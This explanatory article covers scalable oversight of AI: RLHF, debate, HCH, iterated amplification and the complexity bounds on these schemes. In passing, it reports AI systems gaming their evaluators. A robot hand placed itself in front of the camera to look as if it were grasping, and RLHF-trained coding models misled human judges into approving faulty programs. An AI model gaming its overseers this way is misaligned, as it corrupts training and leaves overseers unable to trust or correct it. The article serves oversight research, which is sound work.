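# Using language models to amplify human reasoning in AI oversight

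## What does it mean to amplify human judgement with a language model?

A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces text in response to text. Amplifying human judgement with a language model means using its output to help a person evaluate something they could not evaluate well alone, such as a proof, a medical summary or a long piece of code. The idea is part of AI safety research, where the work being evaluated usually comes from another AI system. The overseer is whoever does the evaluating, whether a person, a model or both together.

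Developers need overseers because they train AI systems partly on people's opinions of the systems' outputs. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues find that training for alignment, which means getting AI systems to behave as people prefer, involves human judgement at every stage, from choosing the data to monitoring the finished system in use. They think the central challenge is to amplify those judgements so that they stay reliable when the systems exceed unaided human expertise.

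### How a judgement becomes a training signal

The best-known way of training on opinions is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In reinforcement learning a system tries things, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards whatever earned more. For many tasks nobody can write the formula for the reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, got round this by showing people pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a video game, and asking which clip they preferred. They then trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the answers. If the reward model gives the two clips total rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$, its predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

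$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

If two options have equal rewards, the predicted probability that a person chooses either one is 50%. If one option leads by one point, the probability that the person chooses it is about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The robot then learns from the reward model's scores, and the person only occasionally supplies new comparisons.

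Reinforcement learning can take thousands of hours of trial and error, which is more than people can score, so they judge only a small part of it. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the AI company's announcement of the same work, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons. A person spent less than an hour making them, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of experience.

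The recipe for language models is similar. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps: train a model to follow instructions, collect people's preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them, then train the language model to score well on that reward model. RLHF is now only one part of a language model's later training. When a computer can check the answer, as with a sum or a program that comes with tests, developers also use the result of the check as the reward. Human judgement matters most where no such check exists.

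Errors in human judgement also carry over into the training. OpenAI warned in 2017 that training on human feedback works only as well as the evaluator's sense of what looks correct. In one experiment, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that helped the evaluators judge depth. Every proposal for amplified judgement follows the same strategy of improving the evaluator's judgement rather than changing the learning method.

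### A program that its judge cannot read

Suppose a person who cannot program has to approve a 5,000-line payroll program written by a model. They can check whether the totals on a few payslips look right, but they cannot see that the program pays overtime twice in a month with five Fridays, or that any employee can change a colleague's bank details. If developers train the model on such approvals, they reward any program that gets a few ordinary payslips right, including one with hidden faults. *Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses a similar case, in which a model writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run.

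It is easy to confuse how good a program is, how good a person thinks it is, and how good the reward model predicts the person will think it is. Training optimizes the last of these. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the harm this does. A pilot study had shown them that people check a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded a small coding model for passing the two easiest tests of each problem. Ten students with Python experience then had ten minutes per program to decide whether it worked. They approved 29.6% of the wrong programs the model wrote before this training and 47.9% of those it wrote afterwards. The share of programs that were correct hardly rose.

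Those figures should be heavily discounted. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an article on the blog of the machine learning conference ICLR, reports that the training code cut off the text of about a third of the programming problems and capped answers at 384 tokens (word fragments). The cap may have favoured the dense, unreadable programs that fooled the students. The faults were worse in a parallel experiment with questions about stories, where the reward model never saw the story and the model in training usually saw too little of it to find the answer. When the critics fixed both faults and used a newer base model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the tests on people, and they accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. So the mechanism is sound, but the study is poor evidence of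 how strong it is in ordinary training.

More time would not be enough for the payroll judge, who also lacks the skill. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) concludes more generally that direct training on human feedback is not enough for tasks that are both vague and hard to supervise, because human approval on those tasks does not indicate correctness.

### What a model can do for the judge

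A model can help the person judge the payroll program by explaining in plain words what a part of it does, pointing to the line that pays overtime twice, or suggesting a payslip that would expose the fault. The person considers this help and decides. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google DeepMind, calls this rater assistance. The weakness of this approach is that a person who cannot read the code may also be unable to tell whether to trust the model's explanation of it.

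Alternatively, the person can delegate by breaking the decision into smaller questions and sending each to a separate call to the model. One call might check whether anyone but the payroll clerk can change bank details, and another whether every payment passes through the tax calculation. Each call may include only the few hundred lines it needs, and the person combines the answers without opening the code. The result then depends more on how the person divides the problem, because the answers can all be correct and still miss a fault that arises only when two parts of the program interact, or one that the person didn't think to ask about.

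A model can also judge in the person's place, reading the program and returning a verdict that the person accepts without checking. Software companies already use models in a similar way. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, Claude reviews every proposed change to the company's code before it goes in. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, in an analysis of past incidents on the company's website, such a review would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible. It would have missed the rest, though the company's engineers had missed every bug in the analysis.

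In practice, these arrangements overlap. Jain and colleagues also study what they call hybridization, in which the AI rater's verdict stands when the rater is confident and people decide the remaining cases. RLHF has used a model as a judge since 2017, with the reward model scoring nearly every output and people judging only a sample. Proposals differ in how much a model's output decides and how much of that output a person checks.

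### The vocabulary of the field

Two definitions of scalable oversight are in use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) traces one to a 2016 paper that posed the problem of making good use of limited human oversight. The other, from *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), concerns overseeing systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task needs. The later definition applies here. Google DeepMind calls oversight in this sense "amplified oversight", because "scalable" can also suggest merely coping with a large number of inputs.

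Amplification means combining a person or a model with several model calls so that together they answer questions better than the person or model would alone. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) uses $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$ to denote a human expert $H$ working on a problem with several copies of the current model $X$. The payroll judge who delegates questions is an example of amplification. HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH") is the idealized version, in which the helpers are copies of the person, and each copy can consult helpers of the same kind.

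Amplified systems are slow, so developers use distillation, which trains one model to give the slow system's answers directly. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes amplification and distillation together. Weaker systems answer simple questions, the user combines their answers into a best guess at a hard question, and a stronger system learns to produce that guess. The stronger system can then answer the simple questions in the next round. Repeating this cycle is called iterated amplification.

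In debate, two models argue opposing sides and a weaker judge decides who is right. One model might argue that the payroll program is safe to use, while the other argues that it is not and quotes the lines that let an employee change a colleague's bank details. The judge can then weigh a few lines and an argument about them instead of 5,000 lines. The usual baseline for debate is consultancy, in which a single model argues for one assigned answer, which may be wrong. The judge hears no opponent in consultancy, so the difference between its results and those of debate measures what the opponent adds.

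In critique, which is simpler, a model lists the flaws it finds in a piece of work, and the judge uses the list. Recursive reward modelling builds on this kind of help. People train an assistant with human feedback, use it to help them give feedback to a more capable model, and then repeat the process with still more capable models. Bowman and colleagues group critique, amplification and recursive reward modelling together because in each of them people supervise a model with help from an assistant that they supervise in the same way.

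In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model supplies the preferences that people supply in RLHF. In the best-known version, Constitutional AI, people write principles and a model applies them. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes the principles as a partial substitute for continuous human judgement. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), however, counts the move towards RLAIF as one more reason to doubt that human feedback will keep correcting models reliably.

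Automated reviewers like Anthropic's are in daily use, but as of October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues had found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols, such as debate, in production.

### Asymmetry of ability, compute and time

Writers on oversight often describe an "asymmetry" between the overseer and the system, which can mean several different gaps. One is in ability: the model can program, and the person judging its payroll program cannot. Another is in compute, the amount of calculation each side can do. A model may have tried thousands of versions of the program before submitting one, while even an equally skilled overseer has time to read it only once. Theoretical work on debate concentrates on this second gap. It studies how hard a question a judge can settle in a modest number of computational steps by listening to two debaters with unlimited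 compute.

The remaining gap is between how much models produce and how much people have time to review. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude wrote more than 80% of the merged code. The company cautions that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but reviewers still have to read those lines. Bodkin and colleagues expect volume to overwhelm human oversight well before models produce work that experts cannot understand, and they quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

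The gaps can occur separately. An expert programmer with forty payroll programs to approve by Friday has the skill to judge them but not enough time, while a non-programmer with one program and a free month has the time but not the skill. Fixing one gap can leave another unchanged or widen it. Debate may let the non-programmer reach a sound verdict, but someone has to spend time following each debate. A model judge can review any number of programs, but someone must still be able to tell whether it judges them well.

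### What a proposal has to achieve

An amplified overseer has to be accurate, and for training, being right on average isn't enough. A model that learns from the overseer's verdicts drifts towards whatever the overseer wrongly approves, so rare errors can become common. Adding more helpers improves accuracy less than it seems to if they all make the same mistakes. For example, ten model calls that all overlook the fifth Friday are little more accurate than one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* identifies weighing such correlated evidence as a problem that neither debate nor recursive reward modelling solves well.

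The overseer also has to be fast enough to make many judgements. The contractors of 2017 needed three to five seconds per comparison, so 900 comparisons took about an hour. If a careful, assisted comparison of two payroll programs took three hours, 900 would take 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. Most proposals therefore pair a slow overseer with a fast imitation of it, produced by distillation or through a reward model, which is why it matters so much that the imitation is faithful.

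Finally, the verdict must still express the person's own judgement. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* notes that no outside objective guides the learning in iterated amplification, and that the goal lies only in how the person coordinates the copies. People disagree about whether an actual person is needed. In a discussion under the blog version of *Human-AI Complementarity*, Sophie Bridgers, one of its authors, argued that an action accords with human values only if people would endorse it under good conditions, so people must stay in the loop to confirm that they do. A commenter replied that a committee of people is a physical system like any other, so an AI that could predict its verdict accurately could act on the prediction without the committee having to meet.

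The reply depends on the predictions being accurate, and checking that takes some real human verdicts. The number needed varies by question. Whether the payroll program deducts the right tax does not depend on who is asking, and the person loses nothing if a model supplies the answer. But the company's own people have to decide whether the clerk should be able to see everyone's salary, and a model's answer to that is at best a forecast of theirs.

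## How do HCH and iterated amplification work?

HCH is a thought experiment about what a person would conclude if they could look into every side question that mattered. Iterated amplification is a training method that is meant to get a model to reach similar conclusions. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defined HCH in a January 2016 blog post, which he reposted as *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). He developed iterated amplification with colleagues at OpenAI.

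In the definition, a person called Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult that same machine. The definition refers to itself, and so does the name, because the last H in "HCH" stands for "HCH".

### The tree of consultations

Suppose Hugh has to decide whether the payroll program is safe to use, but he knows only enough programming to follow forty lines of code, not 5,000. He asks the machine whether anyone but the clerk can change bank details, and whether employees get the right pay every month. The machine's answer to the question about pay is whatever Hugh would say with the machine's help, so it is as if a second Hugh had received that question. The second Hugh asks what happens in a month with five Fridays, and what happens when someone leaves in the middle of a month. A third Hugh gets the question about Fridays, reads the forty lines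 that calculate overtime, and reports that the program pays overtime twice. The second Hugh passes this on to the first, who rejects the program.

Each Hugh can ask several questions, so the consultations form a tree with the original question at the top. Every copy has the same knowledge and skill as Hugh, so they add only time and attention. In the ideal version, the machine answers immediately, however much work the copies below do.

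Readers of the post asked how the tree ends. If Hugh forwards his question unchanged, every copy does the same and nobody does any work. Vaniver, a commenter, replied that some strategies do end, such as when Hugh answers whatever he can alone and splits only the questions that are too complicated for him. He can also note on each question how many times it has already been split, or report back that he made no progress. In Vaniver's example, Hugh cannot prove a mathematical conjecture but sees that three smaller results would be enough to prove it. He asks for each result separately, and the copy working on one may in turn need three smaller results. Messages travel only up and down the tree, so copies in different branches could prove the same small result thousands of times.

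### Why Christiano called it enlightened judgement

Christiano offered HCH as the best precise specification he had of "a human's enlightened judgment", though he said it had plenty of problems. Most of the reasoning is in his earlier post, *Implementing our considered judgment*. The answer to a complicated question depends on the answers to many others. For example, how long a flight takes depends on the weather, congestion at the destination and the competence of the crew, which in turn depends on each crew member. A person with limited time has to guess at most of these answers. Christiano therefore imagines spending a few days on a question with all the usual tools, such as programs, experiments and conversations, plus an oracle. The oracle immediately gives his considered judgement on any other question, meaning the answer he would have reached after the same few days with the same oracle.

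Let $J$ be a function that answers questions, and let $R[J]$ be the answers the person gives when they can call on $J$. Considered judgement is then any $J$ for which

$$J = R[J]$$

Mathematicians call such a $J$ a fixed point. Further thought, even with access to all of $J$'s answers, does not change the person's views, a state that Christiano calls reflective equilibrium. The definition requires a person, a time limit and rules about what the person may consult, all of which can be stated exactly, but it does not require a theory of good judgement.

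Chess shows how HCH can produce answers that the person could not work out alone. To decide whether White can force a win from a position, the person lists White's legal moves and asks the oracle whether White still wins after each one. If any answer is yes, White wins. The copies do the same with the positions they receive, until they reach checkmates, which anyone who knows the rules can recognise. If everyone is careful and handles draws and repeated positions properly, the top-level answer is correct, even though nobody has looked more than one move ahead.

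The equation always has a solution, as long as $J$ may answer at random. Christiano limits every question and answer to a one-gigabyte file and applies Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Randomness matters if, for example, Hugh asks the machine the yes-or-no question he has received and then gives the opposite answer. No fixed answer from the machine can match Hugh's. But if the machine says "yes" with probability $p$, Hugh says "yes" with probability $1-p$, and the two probabilities are equal when $p = 1/2$.

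There can also be too many solutions. If Hugh repeats what the machine tells him, every value of $p$ is consistent, so the definition does not settle what HCH answers. Christiano accepted this in the comments on his 2018 post. He wrote that when the questions do not lead down to ones that Hugh can answer alone, HCH is a class of solutions, and someone has to rule out the bad ones. When every chain of questions ends, as in Vaniver's strategy, there is only one solution, though it may still be a poor one if Hugh reasons badly.

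### Weak HCH and strong HCH

In weak HCH the copies exchange only short texts, which is enough for many questions. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a review by Ought, a research organisation that studied how to divide up reasoning, gives the example of multiplying 351 by 5,019 when each person has 15 minutes. Hugh can ask one copy for 300 × 5,019 and another for 51 × 5,019, then add their answers, 1,505,700 and 255,969, to get 1,761,669. But he cannot sort a million numbers this way, because he could not even read them all in 15 minutes.

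Strong HCH solves this with pointers, which are labels that stand for objects without displaying them. Suppose Hugh gets the question "What is the largest salary in #1?", where #1 points to a list of a million salaries. He opens #1 and sees only "the list #2 followed by the list #3". He asks one copy for the largest salary in #2 and another for the largest in #3, gets the answers 48,000 and 61,000, and returns 61,000. The copies split their lists in the same way until each list holds a single number, which takes about twenty halvings, and nobody reads more than a line or two. Hugh can also pass on a pointer without opening it, or give one as his answer, which would let him return a sorted list that is too long to write out.

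A pointer can also refer to another copy as it was at a particular moment. Hugh might ask a copy to study the overtime rules, and get back an answer and a pointer, @2, to that copy as it was just after answering. He can then send @2 a follow-up question without explaining the background again. If the follow-up leads nowhere, he can return to @2 and ask something else, and the copy won't remember the failed attempt. He can also give the pointer to a different copy, who can then question @2 too. Ought points out that nobody can save and restore a real person this way. With real workers, it instead has one worker continue from another's written notes, so anything the first worker knew but did not write down is lost.

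Pointers also greatly expand what the tree can compute in theory, because a problem can be longer than any one person has time to read.

### Versions that someone could build

Nobody can imitate Hugh perfectly or run an endless tree, so Christiano defined versions of HCH around components that could exist. Write $H(Q, M)$ for the answer Hugh gives to question $Q$ when he can consult a machine $M$. The ideal is the machine for which

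$$\mathrm{HCH}(Q) = H(Q, \mathrm{HCH})$$

If $P$ is some real algorithm for making predictions, HCH-P is the machine for which

$$\mathrm{HCH}^P(Q) = P\text{'s prediction of } H(Q, \mathrm{HCH}^P)$$

Here Hugh consults the imperfect predictor, which predicts what he will answer after consulting it. Max-HCH replaces the predictor with a reinforcement learner $A$ that looks for the output Hugh will rate most highly, and Hugh can consult max-HCH while rating outputs. The market version replaces the predictor with traders who bet on what Hugh will say after he has consulted the market's predictions.

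HCH-P can give a different answer from $P$'s prediction of HCH. Suppose $P$ wrongly takes the payroll program's tax table to be up to date. Hugh asks HCH-P about the table, is told that it is fine, and approves the program. $P$ correctly predicts that this Hugh says "approve", so HCH-P gives that answer, and the error about the table leads to an error about the whole program. In HCH itself, a copy of Hugh would compare the table with the published rates and find the fault. If asked to predict HCH, $P$ might correctly predict that it would find a fault, even without knowing the rates, because $P$ might have learned that thorough checks of payroll software usually find one.

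Although Christiano expects HCH-P to make worse predictions than a direct prediction of HCH, he prefers it because people can train it. Hugh can answer a question with the current machine's help and show the predictor whether it was right, whereas nobody can observe HCH's answer. Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, another version of the post, contains the same argument about max-HCH. A learner that sought HCH's own approval would be much more likely to act well, but conventional training could not produce it because no one could supply the ratings.

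None of the three versions can be more capable than the predictor, learner or market inside it. Christiano guessed in 2016 that max-HCH could probably match its learner and that the other two probably could not match their components, but he said he did not know. He also saw a tension between capability and faithfulness to Hugh. If Hugh is wary of the machine's advice, the system is less capable, but its answers are more likely to serve his interests.

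*Implementing our considered judgment* sketches how Hugh could train such a predictor without answering every question himself. The predictor answers 99% of questions alone. For the other 1%, Hugh works out an answer with its help and adds it to a log that the predictor learns from. Choosing the training questions at random would not work, because almost every random string of text is gibberish. A predictor could be right about 99.999% of such strings and still be wrong about every question that makes sense. Christiano proposes that the predictor also learn which questions people ask while answering others, and that the training questions be drawn from those.

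### The steps of iterated amplification

Iterated amplification builds a machine like HCH-P in stages. The model $X$ starts out knowing nothing useful, and each stage of training gives the person $H$ a slightly better assistant. A single pass goes like this:

1. $H$ receives a question $Q$ from a set of training questions.
2. $H$ writes a smaller question $Q_1$ and reads the current model's answer, $A_1 = X(Q_1)$. $H$ repeats this a fixed number of times and can choose each new question in the light of the earlier answers.
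3. $H$ combines what the model said into an answer $A$ to the original question.
4. The developers train $X$ to produce $A$ directly when it receives $Q$.
5. They start again with the improved $X$.

Steps 2 and 3 are the work of the amplified system, $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$. Training reduces the quantity

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\log p_X(A \mid Q)\big], \qquad A = \mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)(Q)$$

where $p_X(A \mid Q)$ is the probability that $X$ gives the amplified system's answer, and $\mathbb{E}_Q$ is an average over the training questions. The less likely $X$ was to give that answer, the larger the penalty. The target moves, because whenever $X$ improves, so does the system it imitates. If $X$ learned its target perfectly at every stage, the next model would be $X_{n+1} = \mathrm{Amplify}^H(X_n)$, and the process would settle when

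$$X^* = \mathrm{Amplify}^H(X^*)$$

This is the same equation as for considered judgement, with the trained model in place of the oracle, and its solution is HCH. Hubinger (2020) adds in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that training would reach this solution only with unlimited data, model capacity and time.

A puzzle can illustrate two rounds of the process. Eight people, numbered 1 to 8, each always hand a parcel to the same person: 1 hands it to 4, 4 to 7, 7 to 2, 2 to 8, 8 to 5 and 5 to 1, while 3 and 6 hand it to each other. If person 1 has the parcel, who has it after eight passes? $H$ can look up single passes but has time for only a few steps, so $H$ splits a longer series of passes in half and asks about each half.

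At first the model's answers are random, so $H$ works alone on questions about two or three passes. For example, two passes take the parcel from person 1 to person 4 and then to person 7. The model learns to imitate $H$'s answers until it gives them reliably. In the first round of amplification, $H$ gets questions about four to seven passes. To find who has the parcel four passes after person 1, $H$ asks the model who has it after two passes and gets "7". $H$ then asks who has it two passes after person 7, gets "8", and answers 8. The model learns to give this answer in one step. In the second round, $H$ gets the original question and asks the model who has the parcel after four passes. The model now answers "8" directly. $H$ then asks who has it four passes after person 8, gets "7", and answers 7, which is correct.

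$H$ did the same small amount of work in both rounds, yet the second answer covered twice the distance. Two more rounds would bring the model to journeys of 63 passes. But errors can build up. If the model is correct on 99% of four-pass journeys and its errors are independent, an answer that relies on two such journeys is correct about 98% of the time, and the model that imitates those answers will usually do a little worse.

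No stage of this process runs the whole tree. Each training answer requires only one level of splitting, because the model learns to approximate the levels below. According to *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, the 2018 paper that introduced the method, the finished model should approximate the behaviour of an exponentially large team of copies of $H$. But the model trains only on questions and answers, not on the tree, so it may find shortcuts that treat a problem as a whole instead of splitting it as the team would. This makes the method more practical, since solving the pieces of a problem separately is often much less efficient than considering them together. It also means that people can't check the model's reasoning by checking how $H$ splits questions.

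Iterated amplification resembles the training of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go. AlphaZero used its network to search through possible moves, which produced better moves than the network alone, and then trained the network to choose those moves directly. The rules of each game determine who has won, which gave AlphaZero's search an outside standard that iterated amplification lacks.

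### What the 2018 experiments tested

Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei tested the method on five puzzles in the 2018 paper. One was the parcel problem, with up to 64 people and 63 passes. The other four were working out the value of a variable defined in terms of other variables, finding the length of the shortest route through a network of one-way links, finding the label belonging to a connected group of points, and adding up the values that matched a pattern. The model was a small neural network with no human language, and its input was lists of facts written in a vocabulary of 10 to 30 symbols.

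The researchers used a short program for each puzzle, instead of a person, to play the part of $H$, with a fixed rule for splitting questions. They then trained another model, $H'$, to imitate that program's choices, and $X$ learned from $\mathrm{Amplify}^{H'}(X)$. Like a reward model, $H'$ is meant to save a person's time. It only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers, which should take far fewer examples than learning to solve the whole task. It also has to keep learning, because the answers it works with change as $X$ improves.

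Hubinger describes a simpler arrangement, in which $X$ answers a fixed share of the questions in the person's place, or does so more often when it is confident. He regards the result as effectively the same. Whether it is depends on how well the model imitates the person on those questions, and especially on how well its confidence predicts whether it is right.

Most of the rules split a question into smaller ones, but the rule for shortest routes was circular. To find the first step from one point to another, the program sent $X$ that same question. It then picked an alternative, either a second answer from $X$ or a random neighbouring point, and used $X$'s estimates of distance to decide which of the two to return. Circular questions can leave HCH undefined. Here the program could check against the facts whether a proposed step existed, and the random alternatives allowed it to improve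 on a poor answer. On all the puzzles, $H$ could return a question mark when the answers it received were inconsistent or inconclusive.

The researchers compared the method with ordinary supervised learning, in which the model sees the correct answer to every training question. Iterated amplification solved all five puzzles with at most a modest increase in training steps. It also needed about twice as much computation per question, because the system generated its own training answers. Supervised learning used tens of millions of correct answers, whereas iterated amplification used between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to $H$ per puzzle. $H$ directly received only elementary facts, such as a single pass of the parcel.

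This is good evidence that a model can learn stably from a target that changes as the model learns, and that it can get from correct small steps to correct answers to large questions without being shown any of those answers. However, the rules for splitting questions were correct, and a program applied them without error. The researchers write that the results don't show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks, or whether a model could learn the messier ways people would do it. They also chose puzzles with known answers so that they could measure success, but the method is meant for tasks whose answers can't be checked this way.

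The training questions were another simplification. They have to include every kind of smaller question that $H$ might ask, or the model will face kinds of questions it wasn't trained on. Christiano had run into the same difficulty in *Implementing our considered judgment*. The researchers could choose a suitable mix for the puzzles in advance, but for real tasks they would have to build one by starting with the questions people care about and adding the smaller questions those lead to.

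For real tasks, the researchers argue by analogy. They imagine a person comparing two designs for a city's public transport by asking copies of the model about each design's usefulness, cost and risks. The copies can divide these questions further, for instance into which routes each design serves badly or how much disruption construction would cause. Organisations of people often outperform individuals, and the researchers argue that copies of a model should be easier to coordinate than people because they have no careers or conflicting interests to manage. The model can learn from ten copies working together even if they do only 10% better than one, so the teamwork need not be efficient.

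Someone also has to weigh the answers about transport against one another, deciding how much a cheaper design is worth if it serves fewer people, or how to balance costs now against costs in thirty years. The researchers hoped the model would learn these value judgements from how $H$ combines the answers, while it learned to forecast ridership. None of the five puzzles contained a value judgement, so the experiments could not test this.

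### Imitation, approval and reward

In the method described so far, $X$ learns by imitation, which Hubinger calls imitative amplification. In approval-based amplification, $X$ proposes an answer, the person rates it with help from $X$, and $X$ learns to give answers that get higher ratings. This is a practical form of max-HCH. In recursive reward modelling, $X$ learns to score well on a reward model fitted to the assisted person's feedback.

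In the payroll example, a model trained by imitation learns to write the verdict that Hugh would have written with the model's help. A model trained on approval learns to write the verdict that Hugh, with the same help, rates most highly, even if he would never have thought of it himself. Reward modelling could instead train a model to write the payroll program. The reward can then depend on the finished program, so the model can learn to take an early step that helps only a thousand steps later.

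According to Hubinger, only imitation-based amplification generally leads to HCH. In the limit, approval-based amplification gives a tree in which people alternate with models. A person at the top consults a model trained to win the approval of another person, who consults an older model trained in the same way. Recursive reward modelling gives a similar tree, with reward-trained models between the people. Judging whether HCH is safe requires knowing how a large number of people would behave. For the other trees, it also requires knowing how models behave when training rewards them for pleasing a judge, which Hubinger thinks makes any guarantee difficult. He notes that approval training does lead to HCH if the person first works out their own answer and then scores the model only by how close it came, but this loses the advantage of answers that no person would have produced.

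That advantage could be large, because people are often better at recognising a good idea than at having one. Ratings may therefore teach a model more than examples do, with less effort from the person. But, as in RLHF, a model can also win high ratings with ideas that are merely convincing. If the faults in those ideas take years to appear, approval training will look better than it is. Reward modelling carries a further risk if models learn to pursue distant results, because different models in the tree may then work towards different final answers and compete to influence what the person at the top decides.

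The 2018 experiments used imitation, the version of iterated amplification with the clearest theoretical target. But Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei suspected that in many important applications developers would instead learn a reward function from the amplified system and train the model to maximise it. In those applications, the trained model might not give good answers even if HCH would.

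## How much could HCH solve, and what would it cost to run?

The copies in an HCH tree know only what Hugh knows, so what the tree can solve depends on how much extra labour can achieve. Researchers have studied this with complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much time and memory they need. In theory, HCH with pointers could answer any question that an algorithm can settle. But a real tree would be too expensive to run even for much easier questions, so HCH's practical value depends on how much of the tree's work a trained model can reproduce cheaply.

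### Problems sorted by time and memory

Complexity theorists study how the work needed to answer a question grows with the question's length, $n$. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$. For a question of 100 symbols, $n^2$ is only 10,000 steps.

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. One such problem is working out who wins a game of Go that has a limit on the number of turns. A program can try one line of play at a time and reuse the same memory for the next, so it needs little memory but may take exponential time. EXP contains the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, such as $2^n$ steps for an input of $n$ symbols. For 100 symbols, that is about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$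 steps, which would take a computer doing a billion steps a second about 40 trillion years.

R is the class of decidable problems, which are those that some algorithm always answers correctly, however much time and memory it uses. Some problems lie outside R, such as predicting, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop running.

Each of these classes contains the one before it. EXP is provably larger than P, and nearly all complexity theorists believe that PSPACE is also larger than P.

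### Treating the person as an algorithm

To apply these classes to oversight, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, replaced the human judge with an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm and put no limit on the models' computing power. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), Hubinger extended the idea to amplification and several other schemes. By his definition, a scheme reaches a class if, for every problem $L$ in the class, the person has a polynomial-time strategy with the following property. Any model $M$ that minimises the training loss under that strategy answers every question $x$ correctly:

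$$M(x) = \text{yes} \iff x \in L$$

The person can use a different strategy for each problem, and consulting the model counts as a single step, no matter how much computing the model does. The definition does not require the person to be able to check the model's answers. Hubinger notes that the person would have reason to trust them only if they assumed that training had reached its optimum.

| Scheme | Class it reaches | Why |
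|---|---|---|
| Imitating the person alone | P | The person has only polynomial time |
| Debate | PSPACE | A debate follows one line of argument through a very large tree |
| Weak HCH, first proof | PSPACE | Each copy passes on the full state of a computation |
| Weak HCH, second proof | EXP | Copies ask only about single facts within a computation |
| Strong HCH | R | Pointers let copies handle a computation of any size |

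Hubinger's results for HCH are lower bounds, so the schemes might solve more than he proved.

### One step per copy

The first proof uses a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that reads one cell at a time. A fixed table of rules takes the machine's current state and the symbol under the head, and gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. Every algorithm can run on such a machine. If a problem is in PSPACE, some Turing machine solves it using a polynomial number of cells.

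Hugh's strategy is to write down the machine's starting position and ask a copy of himself what the outcome will be. A copy who receives a position carries out one step. If the machine stops there, the copy reports the outcome. Otherwise the copy sends the new position, including the whole tape, to another copy and repeats the answer it gets back.

Suppose the question is whether the string 101 contains an even number of 1s. The machine starts in the state "even", switches between "even" and "odd" whenever it reads a 1, and moves one cell to the right after each symbol. The first Hugh passes on the starting position. The second reads the 1, changes the state to "odd" and passes that on. The third reads the 0 and leaves the state unchanged, and the fourth reads the last 1 and changes it back to "even". The fifth finds an empty cell, sees that the state is "even" and answers yes, and the other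 four repeat that answer. The same routine works for any PSPACE problem.

The proof that the answer is right uses induction on the number of steps left. A copy with one step left answers correctly without help. A copy with two steps left carries out one step and repeats the answer of a copy with one step left, so it is also correct, and the same argument extends to any number of steps. At its optimum the trained model satisfies $M(q) = H(q, M)$ for every question $q$, so it gives the same answers as this chain of copies. Each copy needs only polynomial time, because the tape is short enough to read and rewrite.

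The chain can be extremely long. A machine with ten states, two symbols and 100 cells has $10 \times 100 \times 2^{100}$ possible configurations, or about $10^{33}$, and it may pass through a large share of them before it stops.

### Single facts and pointers

This strategy fails for EXP, because a machine that runs for exponentially long may fill a tape that is too long to read. A commenter under Hubinger's post sketched a way round this, and Hubinger, who was already adapting his similar proof for another scheme, agreed that it worked. The copies ask about single facts, such as the machine's state and the symbol under its head at step $i$, instead of passing on the tape. To answer, a copy asks for the same two facts at step $i-1$, asks which symbols lay on either side of the head, and applies one rule. A copy can answer questions about step 0 without help. The step numbers are enormous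 but quick to write, since $2^{100}$ takes only 101 binary digits.

The copies in this tree repeat a great deal of work. The number of consultations roughly doubles, or worse, with each step back in time, so a computation of only 100 steps could lead to something like $2^{100}$ consultations, even though there are at most about 10,000 different questions to answer. A trained model avoids this repetition because once it has learned the answer to a question, it can give that answer whenever the question comes up. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) proves a similar theorem for language models that call themselves, with the same warning that the calls may go exponentially deep.

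For strong HCH, Hubinger reuses the first strategy but replaces the two halves of the tape with pointers. Each copy reads one symbol, writes one symbol, and passes on pointers to the tape on either side. The tape can then be any length, so the copies can run any machine that eventually stops, which covers all of R. If a machine never stops, the copies keep asking questions forever, and HCH has no unique answer.

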